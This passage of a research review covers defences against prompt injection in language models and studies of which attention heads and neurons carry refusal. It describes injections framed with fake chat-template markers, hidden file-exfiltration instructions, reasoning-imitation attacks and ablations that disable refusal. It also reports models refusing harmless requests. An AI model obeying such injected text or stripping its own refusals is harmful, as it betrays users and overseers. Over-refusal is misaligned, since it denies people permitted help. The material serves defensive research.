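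Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), a team at OpenAI, give a formal version of the company's priority order in *IH-Challenge*. System instructions come first, followed by those of the application's developer, the user and the tools. Let $A_0$ be all possible replies and $S_i$ the replies that satisfy the instructions of role $i$. Going down the order, the set of acceptable replies becomes

$$A_i = \begin{cases} A_{i-1} & \text{if no reply belongs to both } A_{i-1} \text{ and } S_i \\ A_{i-1} \cap S_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

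If the system message demands valid JSON and the user wants fewer than fifty words, the model should do both. If the user wants plain prose instead, no reply can satisfy both, and the JSON rule stands. (Taken literally, the formula discards all of a user's instructions when one of them conflicts, but the intention is to discard only the conflicting one.)

Under this rule, the model could follow an instruction on a web page as long as it didn't conflict with a higher-priority instruction. Under a stricter policy, instruction–data separation, the model treats everything on the page as data. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Heads of Security* that the stricter policy doesn't suit every task. For example, an agent installing a software package may have to follow the instructions that come with it.

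### Control tokens in untrusted text

Role tags cannot separate instructions from data if outsiders can write them. Anyone can type a template's markers into a message or a web page. The tokenizer then either converts them into real control tokens or splits them into ordinary text tokens. Either way, the text looks the same on screen and in the logs. Because the tokenizer runs on the server, the operator decides how the markers are tokenized.

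In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this decision. They gave open models tool results that contained an injected instruction framed by imitation template markers. The markers reached the model as control tokens in one condition and as ordinary text tokens in another. Splitting the markers into ordinary tokens adds 7 to 33 tokens, so the researchers split ordinary words elsewhere in the first condition until the token counts matched. The table gives the share of 400 cases in which the model called the harmful tool named in the injection.

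| Model | Real control tokens | Same text as ordinary pieces | No template markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% |

In three of the four models, most of the injection's success came from the control tokens. On Qwen3-8B, the wording of the markers was enough for the injection to work, apparently because the model inferred in its written reasoning that a new turn had begun. With reasoning turned off, the difference between the first two conditions grew from 8 to 50 percentage points. The effect carried over to complete multi-step tasks, where the difference was 10 points for Qwen3-8B and 7 for the related 32-billion-parameter model.

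Zhan and colleagues suggest that control tokens gain this authority in post-training, where they appear only at actual boundaries between turns. In all three pairs of models they compared, the instruction-tuned version responded more strongly to real control tokens than the base version.

A widely used tokenizer library has an option that encodes typed markers as ordinary text, but it covers only the tokens that a model's configuration declares as special. Many configurations leave out the markers that surround tool calls and tool results. Among the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, Zhan and colleagues found this gap in 33 of 67 distinct configurations, which 255 of the models use. Injections still gained 9 to 20 points from using only these markers.

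A serving system should therefore tokenize each piece of untrusted text separately, with every reserved token disabled, including the tool markers. The software can then insert the template's own markers directly as token IDs and check that no reserved ID appears in the untrusted text. Deleting suspicious characters is cruder because it would damage a legitimate page about chat templates. Neither measure is sufficient alone, because attackers who searched for alternative markers regained most of their success on all four models.

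### Measuring which role a model perceives

A model may not rely on role tags even when they are all genuine. Ye and colleagues built role probes to find out which role a model internally assigns to each token.

Ordinary conversations are poor training data for such a probe. User text carries user tags and also sounds like a user, so a probe could score well by recognising questions and requests. The researchers instead took about 250 passages of ordinary web text per model and wrapped each one in the tags of all five roles. The wording was identical under every tag, which left the effect of the tags as the only thing the probe could learn. They also added random filler where needed to keep the position of the text from giving the role away. For a token with internal state $h_t$, the probe gives a probability for each role $r$:

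$$\text{score}_r(t) = P(r \mid h_t)$$

The researchers then applied the probes to a conversation about growing tomatoes between the open model gpt-oss-20b and a user. The model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the researchers put the whole conversation inside user tags. In that last case, it scored only 2% as user text. The probes had learned only from tags but responded to style, so tags and style seem to affect the model's internal state in much the same way.

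In a larger test with four models, the researchers placed the full text of 200 real conversations inside tool tags, as if it had come from a web page. If the tags determined the perceived role, the last three columns would be 0%, 100% and 0%.

| Model | User text in user tags, scored as user | User text in tool tags, scored as user | User text in tool tags, scored as tool | Assistant text in tool tags, scored as assistant |
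|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% | 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% | 93.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% | 90.4% |

The tool tags raised the tool score of user text from about 0–5% to 9–20%. Style had a much larger effect in all four models.

For system text, position mattered more than the tag. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a properly tagged system prompt at the hundredth token. The prompt's system score was about 5%, while untagged text at the very beginning scored close to 100%. They tested this only on gpt-oss-20b, and a system prompt in the middle of a conversation is unusual. The result fits an earlier finding in *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) that models fine-tuned to tell roles apart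 often relied on task type and closeness to the start of the text. Adding more varied training data tended to fix these shortcuts only one at a time. Changing the position numbers at role boundaries gave the models a clearer signal of each role.

### From perceived role to behaviour

If misperceived roles cause prompt injection, an injected instruction should succeed more often the more strongly it registers as user text. To test this, Ye and colleagues hid the same instruction, to send out a private file, in web pages and introduced it in 212 different ways. Over 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, the success rate rose from 2% in the group where the instruction registered least as user text to 70% in the group where it registered most.

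Some introductions claimed outright that the instruction came from the user, and these might work better for reasons that have nothing to do with perceived roles. The researchers therefore fitted a logistic regression that also included the claimed role:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -2.16 + 6.01\,u + 0.84\,c_{\text{user}} - 0.64\,c_{\text{tool}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of success, $u$ is the user score from 0 to 1, and $c$ indicates the claimed role. With the claimed role held constant, a rise of 0.1 in the user score multiplied the odds of success by $e^{0.601}$, or about 1.8.

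The probes also helped predict how the model would handle ordinary conflicts between instructions. In 160 cases where the system message and the user disagreed, the ratio of system to user scores predicted which one the model would follow with an AUC of 0.74. (AUC measures ranking accuracy, and guessing scores 0.5.) The number of tokens alone gave an AUC of 0.59.

These are correlations, and the model might decide whether to obey based on something else that varies with the probe scores. To get stronger evidence of a cause, Ye and colleagues used a diagnostic attack that imitates a model's own reasoning. It succeeded about 60% of the time on models that otherwise refused almost every harmful request. When they rewrote the imitations in ordinary prose but kept the argument, average success fell from 61% to 10%, and the reasoning score also fell.

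The intervention shows that style matters, but it provides weaker evidence that style works by changing the role the model perceives. The new wording could also make the argument less effective in other ways. A more direct test would keep the text the same and add or remove the role signal inside the model, as Arditi and colleagues did with the refusal direction.

Differences between the experiments may explain why the probe results also seem to conflict with the large effect of control tokens that Zhan and colleagues measured. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, the tokens made an injection more authoritative, whereas Ye and colleagues found that a tool tag did little to make user-like text less user-like. Tags may increase a text's authority more effectively than they reduce it. The two teams also used different models, and control tokens contributed least in Qwen3, the only model family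 they shared.

### Adding a learned role signal to every token

In a standard model, the word "kill" enters the first layer as the same vector whether the user typed it or it came from a web page. Only the few tokens of the role tag are different, and attention has to carry that information to everything that follows. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Instructional Segment Embedding* that this signal is likely to fade over a long text. Their remedy is to mark every token. The model learns one vector for each role and adds it to each token's usual vector:

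$$e_m = E^{\text{tok}}[x_m] + E^{\text{seg}}[h_m]$$

Here $x_m$ is the token at position $m$ and $h_m$ is its role (system, user, data or output). For a model whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, the four roles add only $4 \times 4{,}096 = 16{,}384$ weights. Software sets $h_m$ according to where the text came from, so text on a web page cannot change it.

After fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, Llama-2-13B with these segment embeddings resisted 66.4% of injections, compared with 50.6% for a version with special delimiter tokens. When the training data also contained injections, both versions resisted more than 99% of similar ones. But when injections were placed differently from those in training, the version with segment embeddings resisted 90.3%, compared with 82.9% for the version with delimiter tokens.

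Wu and colleagues also tested refusal directly, using Llama-3-8B trained on general conversations with no examples of harmful requests. Segment embeddings improved the model's resistance to disguised harmful requests in all six categories of harm, by up to 18 points. The same model answered about 10% more harmless requests, although models trained on two other datasets answered slightly fewer. All the conversations were single-turn, and the researchers report limited protection against attackers who adapt to the defence. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) extends the design with a second learned vector for each role.

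### Rotating the data

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) replaced the learned addition with a fixed rotation in *ASIDE*. Instructions keep their usual vectors, and the model turns the vector of every data token by 90 degrees before the first layer. In two dimensions, the rotation is

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R\begin{pmatrix} x_1 \\ x_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -x_2 \\ x_1 \end{pmatrix}$$

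Suppose the vector for "kill" is $(3, 1)$. In the user's question it stays $(3, 1)$, but on a web page it becomes $(-1, 3)$. Both vectors have length $\sqrt{10}$, and their dot product is $3 \times (-1) + 1 \times 3 = 0$, so they are perpendicular.

The rotation also preserves the relations in meaning between the words it rotates. If "process" is $(1, 2)$, it becomes $(-2, 1)$. The dot product of the two words is $3 \times 1 + 1 \times 2 = 5$ before the rotation and $(-1) \times (-2) + 3 \times 1 = 5$ after it. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, which the method rotates in pairs. The method adds no weights, but the model needs fine-tuning to learn what the rotated vectors mean.

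The researchers fine-tuned six base models with 7 to 13 billion weights on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, without any examples of attacks. To measure separation, they placed an unrelated instruction either among the instructions or in the data. A model scores well if it carries out the instruction in the first case and leaves it alone in the second. Their utility measure is how often the model carries out instructions at all. These are the results for four of the models:

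| Model | Separation, standard | Separation, segment embeddings | Separation, ASIDE | Utility, standard | Utility, ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 68.5% | 81.0% | 38.8% | 39.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 62.2% | 80.9% | 60.3% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% | 41.9% | 64.1% | 71.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% | 34.7% | 71.4% | 58.9% | 66.3% |

Improving separation reduced utility more in the other two models, from 70.3% to 63.0% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.0% to 25.3% in Mistral 7B. Mistral also had the largest gain in separation, 44 points. Zverev and colleagues attribute its drop in utility to a fragile measure, since the model did slightly better on a second test of usefulness.

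With ASIDE, prompt injections hidden in text succeeded 4.9% of the time on average, compared with 14.7% for the standard models, and those hidden in code succeeded 8.8% of the time, compared with 15.3%. When users tried to make the model break a system rule, ASIDE lowered their success rate by about 9 percentage points on two tests, by 3 on a third and not at all on a fourth.

Segment embeddings helped much less here than in the original experiments. On Llama 2 13B and a similar set of injections, they raised resistance from 54.7% to 55.8%, whereas Wu and colleagues had measured a gain of nearly 16 points. The benefit evidently depends on details of the training. Probe results from Llama 3.1 8B may explain the weak performance. Both segment embeddings and ASIDE made instructions and data perfectly separable at the input, but in later layers the version with segment embeddings fell back to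 about the level of the standard model, while ASIDE kept more of the separation.

The standard model also separated the two fairly well after several layers, even though half of the data fields in this test contained instructions. Role information was therefore available inside it, which qualifies the idea that tags leave almost no trace. (Position may have helped, since the real instruction came first.)

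When Zverev and colleagues gave injected instructions the unrotated vectors and changed nothing else, the ASIDE model carried out almost twice as many of them. They also varied the rotation angle, and separation in Qwen3 8B peaked at 90 degrees.

### Tests on larger models

ASIDE worked less well when Shilov and colleagues applied it to GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model that had already been post-trained. The model lost the ability to call tools and completed only 10% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test of agents under prompt injection, and almost none in three similar tests. These results are from the best of several adaptations of the method that the researchers tried.

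Their own method, Heads of Security, leaves the token vectors alone and changes how much each attention head takes from untrusted text. Software assigns every token to a channel: trusted, untrusted or template. Each head learns a gate $\sigma(g)$ between 0 and 1 for each channel, and its attention to token $j$ becomes

$$\tilde a_j = \frac{\sigma(g_{c_j})\,e^{s_j}}{\sum_k \sigma(g_{c_k})\,e^{s_k}}$$

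where $s_j$ is the usual attention score and $c_j$ the token's channel. (The full version also lets the gates depend on the channel of the token that is attending.) If a head gives equal scores to the user's request and an injected instruction, each receives half of its attention. With gates of 0.99 and 0.01, the request receives 99%. When all the text belongs to one channel, the gates cancel out and the model works exactly as before.

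Shilov and colleagues compared the gates with ASIDE and with SecAlign, which keeps the standard architecture and trains the model to prefer replies that ignore injections. They trained the gates and SecAlign on the same examples. They ran MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, with and without five worked examples in the prompt.

| Version of GPT-OSS-20B | Weights trained | MMLU-Pro, no examples | MMLU-Pro, five examples |
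|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 72.0% | 68.3% |
| SecAlign | 38 million | 71.6% | 59.4% |
| ASIDE | 21 billion | 71.7% | 52.1% |
| Attention gates | 18,432 | 72.3% | 67.2% |

All the training data was single-turn tasks, and only the gates preserved accuracy on the longer prompts. SecAlign's 70-billion-parameter version often answered one of the worked examples instead of the question. Training many parameters on narrow data may have caused ASIDE's problems too, so its failure at this scale doesn't show that rotation itself is unsuitable.

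The gates also held up better against an attacker model trained to defeat the defences. The attacker's highest success rate was 97% on the original GPT-OSS-20B, 85% with SecAlign and 10% with the gates. On Llama-3.3-70B the rates were 99%, 82% and 1%. An attacker with full access to the weights could still break the gated model, but needed about three times as much computation to succeed half the time.

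Gating also reduced the share of tasks that Llama completed on one agent benchmark when there was no attack, from 33.7% to 18.3%. It made GPT-OSS-20B less likely to warn the user about an injection in an email, with the warning rate falling from 11.0% to 3.1%. Most heads had learned to attend less to untrusted text, but a minority had learned to attend to it more. With only the gates of that minority active, the warning rate rose to 28.2%.

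Shilov and colleagues then applied the role probes of Ye and colleagues to GPT-OSS-20B. With the gates, tool results registered more clearly as tool text, and injected instructions less as user text. This is some of the best evidence so far that perceived role and resistance to injection change together, though the gates alter other things too.

### Training a priority order

Developers can also train the model to respect its existing tags without changing the architecture. OpenAI researchers proposed this in 2024 under the name instruction hierarchy. Guo and colleagues explain why this training is difficult. A model may fail because the task is too hard rather than because it misjudged the conflict between instructions, and it may learn to refuse anything that looks like a conflict.

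They therefore built tasks that are easy apart from the conflict between instructions. For example, a system message might require the word "kiwi" in every reply, and a short program checks whether the reply contains it. During training, a second model writes user or tool messages designed to make the model being trained break the rule, and revises them as that model improves. Some tasks only appear to contain a conflict, such as a request for a password that the system message has declared public. Refusing these requests counts as a failure. Training without these tasks lowered the model's helpfulness score on safety-related conversations from 0.77 to 0.61.

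Reinforcement learning on these tasks raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. The improvement extended to refusal, although no training task involved judging harmful requests. With a safety policy in the system message, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and helpfulness stayed about the same. Guo and colleagues suggest that a harmful request from a user is another conflict with a higher-ranking instruction.

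Scores in science and mathematics did not fall, but a measure of user preference dropped from 0.46 to 0.40, and the share of chat replies that beat those of an older model fell from 71% to 66%. Paid human attackers, who could keep revising their attempts, succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2%. An attacker model trained against the finished version kept improving during training, though more slowly when a second model checked the replies.

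Other researchers vary the training signal. *HIPO* (2026) makes the model as useful to the user as possible while requiring compliance with the system prompt to stay above a threshold:

$$\max_\theta J_{\text{user}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\text{sys}}(\theta) \ge \tau$$

*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) pairs two conflicting text-processing instructions and runs a program for each. The programs' outputs serve as the preferred and rejected replies, so the method doesn't need a human or model judge.

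### The case for each approach

The strongest argument for changing the architecture is that the software sets the role signal and applies it to every token. An attacker can imitate the user's style but can't change which vectors the server rotates or which gates it applies. ASIDE's results on smaller models suggest that the signal helps even without training on examples of attacks, and fewer than 50,000 gate weights can improve robustness substantially with little damage to most other abilities. However, the operator has to know in advance which text to trust. Splitting text into instructions and data is also too coarse when a tool result contains instructions that the user wants the agent to follow.

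A trained priority order can handle such cases because the model judges whether instructions actually conflict. This approach also works with several levels of authority and needs no change to the software that runs the model. Guo and colleagues also have the more convincing evidence on refusal, which comes from a commercial model and realistic conversations. However, training can teach shortcuts, and the model still has to infer roles from tags, whose influence can be outweighed by the style and position of the text.

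Shilov and colleagues' direct comparison favours architecture, but SecAlign's training data was narrow, and Shilov and colleagues expect more varied data to improve SecAlign. None of these studies tested the gates against training as broad as Guo and colleagues' on the same model. The two approaches are also compatible, since the gates learned from preference pairs. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) combines them in Llama-3.1-8B, with new delimiter tokens and segment embeddings for five levels of authority.

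## Refusal and attention heads

Shilov and colleagues made a model more resistant to prompt injection with gates that changed only how much each attention head draws from untrusted text. Other researchers have looked for the heads that refusal depends on. If refusal depends mostly on a few heads, a small disturbance could disable it, but experiments have produced conflicting evidence on whether it does.

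### What one head can contribute

At each position $i$, an attention head compares a query vector $q_i$ with a key vector $k_j$ for every position $j$ up to and including $i$. The comparison determines how much of each value vector $v_j$ the head copies:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The head computes queries, keys and values from the residual stream with three weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. The query vectors have dimension $d$. A fourth matrix, $W_O$, maps the attention-weighted sum of the values to an output $o_i$, which the model adds to the residual stream. The attention weights $a_{ij}$ for one position sum to 1, so a head that attends more to one token attends less to the others.

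For refusal, the important position is the last template token. In the Python question, a head at that position might attend to "process", where the residual stream can already reflect that the thing to be killed is a program. In a harmful request, the same head might copy evidence of harm. Later layers can then turn this evidence into a refusal. (The head can only copy from positions whose keys and values are still in memory, so software that discards some of them to save space can also affect refusal.)

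Because the residual stream is a sum, each head's direct contribution to refusal is simply $o_i \cdot r / \lVert r \rVert$, where $o_i$ is the head's output and $r$ is the refusal direction. This leaves out indirect effects, which occur when a head changes what later layers read.

### Ships and Sahara

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, scored heads by their total effect instead. Their measure, the Safety Head Important Score or Ships, compares the model's next-token probabilities for a harmful request $x$ with and without head $h$:

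$$\mathrm{Ships}(x,h) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x;\theta)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x;\theta \setminus h)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\theta \setminus h$ for the weights with head $h$ ablated. Any change in the prediction raises the score. Zhou and colleagues reason that a model's refusals are so similar that a departure from them probably means compliance, but a head would also score highly if ablating it garbled the output.

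Researchers ablated attention heads in two ways. Multiplying $W_Q$ or $W_K$ by a tiny number flattens the head's attention, so the last token of a 20-token prompt gives about 5% of its attention to each token, whatever the prompt contains. Multiplying $W_V$ by a tiny number leaves the attention pattern unchanged but shrinks the head's output almost to zero.

Ablating the highest-scoring head for each request by flattening its attention raised the attack success rate from 4% to 64% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 27% to 55% for Vicuna-7B, another chat model. One head holds about 0.006% of Llama's weights.

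To find heads that matter across many requests, the researchers collected the last layer's activations for a set of harmful requests and extracted their main directions. They then measured the angles $\phi_r$ between the directions before an ablation and those after it, and used the sum $\sum_r \phi_r$ as the score. The Sahara search uses this score to build a group of heads. It adds the highest-scoring head, keeps it ablated, rescores the others and repeats. For a group of three among Llama's 1,024 heads, this takes about 3,000 measurements, whereas trying every possible group would take 178 million. Because the search adds one head at a time, it can miss heads that matter only in combination.

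Ablating three heads found this way raised the attack success rate on Llama to about 72%. Ablating larger groups raised it less because the model began to write nonsense, which the judge did not count as harmful help. Most of the 1,024 heads had a negligible effect when ablated individually. Ablating the important heads only slightly lowered scores on five general tests, which included reading comprehension and commonsense questions.

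Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B were fine-tuned from the same base model, and their ten highest-scoring heads overlapped substantially. Zhou and colleagues also replaced all the attention weights in the Llama chat model with those of its base model and kept the other weights. The mixed model remained almost as safe as the original. The heads had evidently learned to pick out the relevant information during pretraining, and safety training had mostly changed how the rest of the network used it.

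### Spreading refusal over more heads

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, also found refusal concentrated, using the direct push towards refusal as their score:

$$s_h = \frac{|o_h \cdot r|}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

For each of 50 harmful requests, the heads were ranked by this score and the outputs of the top ones were switched off. Harmful answers became much more common in all four chat models tested. With 50 heads off, for example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with a request it had refused. With around 200 off, replies became very short or incoherent. Unlike the others, the original Qwen model increasingly answered that it wasn't sure what the user meant (4% of replies with 100 heads off and 46% with 200). These replies are harmless but show confusion rather than refusal.

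Some heads ranked near the top for every request. They were mostly in the middle and later layers, whereas Zhou and colleagues found theirs mainly in early layers. Much of this difference probably comes from scoring the heads differently. An early head can have a large total effect through later layers while writing little along the refusal direction.

Huang and colleagues then tried to make refusal less concentrated with a training method called attention head dropout. During training, software randomly switches heads off and scales up the rest:

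$$o_h \leftarrow \frac{m_h}{1-p}\,o_h, \qquad m_h = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{with probability } 1-p \\ 0 & \text{with probability } p \end{cases}$$

With $p = 0.5$, each head is off half the time and doubled the other half, so its average output stays the same. Refusals can't depend on any particular head being present, so the model has to learn ones that many different subsets of heads can produce.

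The researchers fine-tuned each model on its own replies to 256 harmful instructions and to ordinary instructions. They applied dropout, in every layer, only on the harmful instructions, which had a weight of 0.2 in the loss, compared with 0.8 for the ordinary ones. Lower dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.3 could make the models overfit and lose general ability. The table shows the range of harmful answers under four automated attacks, and the share of harmless but alarming-looking requests that the models refused.

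| Model | Harmful answers, original | Harmful answers, after dropout training | Harmless requests refused, original | Harmless requests refused, after dropout training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 38–100% | 0–0.7% | 79.1% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74–100% | 0–1.3% | 62.6% | 60.2% |
| Qwen 7B | 81–100% | 0–2% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 75–100% | 0.7–21% | 14.5% | 13.3% |

Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by at most about one percentage point. After training, harmful answers increased much more slowly as the researchers switched off more heads, so refusal had become less concentrated in a few heads.

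It is less clear that spreading refusal over more attention heads made the models resistant to attack. The new models were compared with the original ones, but they had also received additional training on refusals, which could explain some of the improvement. Comparing them with a model fine-tuned on the same examples without dropout would show how much of the improvement comes from spreading refusal over more heads.

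### Heads that suppress refusal after reasoning

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found attention heads that reduce refusal in reasoning models. They trained a linear probe on 256 examples to predict from the last layer whether a model would refuse, then applied it to every token of the reasoning. In models with weak safety training, the probe's refusal score rose, stayed high for most of the reasoning and dropped abruptly at the last few tokens. The researchers call this drop the refusal cliff.

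The cliff occurs at the fixed tokens that close the reasoning. These tokens are the same for every request, so any difference between harmful and harmless requests has to reach them through attention, as with the post-instruction tokens. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which did better on safety tests, had little or no cliff. Cutting the reasoning short made the cliff smaller and refusals more frequent.

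To trace the cause, Yin and colleagues passed each head's output at the cliff through the probe on its own:

$$s_h = w^\top o_h + b$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and constant. A few heads, scattered across the deeper layers, lowered the refusal score. Ablating 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10% in poorly aligned models. General damage to the model explains this result less easily than it would explain a loss of refusal, although a damaged model also gives less help with harmful requests. The researchers don't recommend ablation as a practical fix because it can harm other abilities.

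Their practical repair is to fine-tune on the examples with the largest cliffs, measured as the difference between the high score during the reasoning and the score at the end. They chose 700 from a collection of about 40,000. These are the results for two models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1:

| Training | Attack success, 8B model | Attack success, 7B model | Reasoning test, 8B model | Reasoning test, 7B model |
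|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% | 42.7% | 45.4% |
| All examples | 2.5% | 1.0% | 40.7% | 42.9% |
| 700 with the largest cliffs | 5.0% | 3.0% | 41.7% | 44.7% |

The smaller set achieved most of the safety gain and reduced accuracy less on the reasoning test, MMLU-Pro. The other selection methods kept 5,600 and 21,600 examples, so the comparison doesn't show whether 700 examples chosen at random would have worked as well.

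The "refusal score" may also measure something other than refusal. The probe's examples of refusal came from harmful requests and its examples of compliance from ordinary conversations, so it could have learned to detect harmful subject matter. The high score during reasoning would then reflect detection of harm rather than a tendency to refuse. This is plausible because Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

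When a user turns off reasoning in Qwen3, the reply starts with an opening and a closing reasoning tag with nothing between them. Yan, Xu and colleagues (*When Thinking Backfires*, 2025) found that some attention heads in Qwen3-4B attend strongly to this empty space when the model receives a harmful request. With reasoning turned on, one of these heads attended mainly to the word "assistant" in the chat template.

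With reasoning off, the model's internal states at the empty space and at the end-of-turn marker also distinguished requests it would refuse from those it would answer. With reasoning on, the states for these two groups overlapped across the reasoning text, although harmful and harmless requests remained easy to tell apart. Ablating the heads that attend to the empty space weakened the internal refusal signal more than ablating random heads did.

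This may explain the effect Latif and colleagues measured when they switched reasoning on in Qwen3. Yan and colleagues observed the same effect. The share of harmful answers rose from 15.4% to 22.9% in the 4-billion-weight model and from 7.6% to 23.1% in the 32-billion-weight model. However, they tested the heads only in the smaller model and measured how ablating them affected the internal signal, so their results don't show how much of the increase in harmful answers these heads cause.

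### Searching heads and neurons together

A search limited to heads can't reveal whether other components matter more. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, therefore let an optimizer choose among heads and neurons. (A neuron here is a single output of a weight matrix.) Each component $u$ has an adjustable number $z_u$, which determines whether it stays on:

$$\hat m_u = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{sigmoid}(z_u) > 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

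Training adjusts these numbers on 100 examples while the model's weights stay fixed. The goal is to find a small set of components that produces refusals and can be removed without harming the model's other abilities. A step from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so the method uses the gradient of the smooth sigmoid to update $z_u$.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct depend strongly on which components the search may remove:

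| Components available to the search | Heads removed | Neurons removed | Attack success rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 0 | 0.8% | 69.7% |
| Heads and neurons | 3.03% | 0.79% | 96.9% | 64.2% |
| Heads only | 8.89% | 0 | 60.2% | 59.3% |
| Neurons only | 0 | 0.32% | 96.1% | 64.2% |

Removing about 91 of the model's 1,024 attention heads disabled refusal less completely than removing a third of a percent of its neurons, and it reduced the model's general knowledge more. However, Yu and colleagues define neurons broadly enough to include parts of attention layers, so the neurons-only search may have removed some of those too. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that refusal in this model depends mainly on the feed-forward networks.

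They also switched off everything except a circuit containing 0.32% of the heads and 1.38% of the neurons. The attack success rate was 0%, which they interpret as complete refusal. This is weak evidence, because a network missing nearly all its parts could hardly give useful help with anything. The removal experiments are more informative, because the damaged model could still answer general questions.

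### Why the ablation results disagree

Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, ablated up to 20 top-ranked heads in three chat models and changed at most one refusal per model. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) similarly found that refusal in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, did not depend on any single head. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that relatively few heads wrote strongly along the refusal directions, but ablating the heads shared by safety refusals and refusals for lack of knowledge had small and inconsistent effects on the internal signal.

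Redundancy could produce such results even if heads matter a lot. Suppose 60 heads each add one unit to the refusal signal, and the model refuses whenever the total is at least 30. An experiment that switches off 20 heads would find no effect, because the remaining 40 units are enough for refusal, while switching off 50 heads in the same model would leave only 10 units and eliminate refusal entirely. In real networks, later components may also compensate for a missing head by performing more of its function, as Yin and colleagues note.

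The type of ablation matters as well. These are the average increases in Llama 2's attack success rate in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, after they ablated between one and five heads. Each cell gives the results for two sets of harmful requests, in percentage points:

| How the researchers chose the heads | Attention flattened | Output shrunk |
|---|---|---|
| Once for all requests | +68, +63 | +2, 0 |
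| Separately for each request | +46, +50 | +22, +30 |

In the earlier work, shrinking the output of heads chosen once for all requests had almost no effect. Srivastava and Panda's result agrees with this, since they also removed the output of a fixed set of heads. A head with flattened attention still writes to the residual stream, but what it writes no longer depends on which tokens are important. A misleading contribution may disrupt later layers more than a missing one. We can't tell from the table, because the two types of ablation also selected mostly different heads. Applying both to the same heads would be a cleaner test.

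The rankings also measure different things. Srivastava and Panda ranked heads by how much attention they paid to the system prompt while the model wrote its reply. A head can attend strongly to the system prompt without carrying any evidence of harm from the user's request. The system prompt also comes at the start of the text, where Leong and colleagues suggested heads may direct attention when nothing is relevant. Huang and colleagues' score ignores the sign of a head's contribution, so a head that suppresses refusal can rank as highly as one that supports it.

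The studies also used different judges. Srivastava and Panda identified refusals by stock phrases, so a reply that opened with an apology and then gave harmful help could still count as a refusal. Huang and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, which assesses the content of the reply.

The choice of model explains only some of the disagreement. Most of Zhou and colleagues' evidence comes from Llama 2, whose refusals may depend more on heads than those of newer models. But Huang and colleagues got different results from Srivastava and Panda on the same model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so that difference must come from the number of heads, the ranking, the requests or the judging. Claims about whether refusal is concentrated in heads therefore mean little without these details.

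### How much is due to architecture

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* compares architecture and training most directly. The researchers trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B to refuse in three ways: with ordinary supervised examples, with examples that included reasoning about safety, and with ORPO, a form of preference training. To measure how much individual components affected refusal, they then swapped activations between the harmful and harmless requests in each of 256 pairs. In the table, positive numbers mean that a component supported refusal, and negative numbers mean that it suppressed refusal.

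| Model | Supervised examples | Examples with reasoning | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | One late attention head (−0.33) | Last feed-forward layer (+0.90) | Spread over feed-forward layers |
| Qwen3 8B | Late feed-forward layers, supporting refusal | One feed-forward layer (−0.36) | One feed-forward layer (+0.48) |
| Gemma 2 9B | Similar effects in all components tested | Two feed-forward layers (−0.44 and +0.25) | Similar effects in all components tested |

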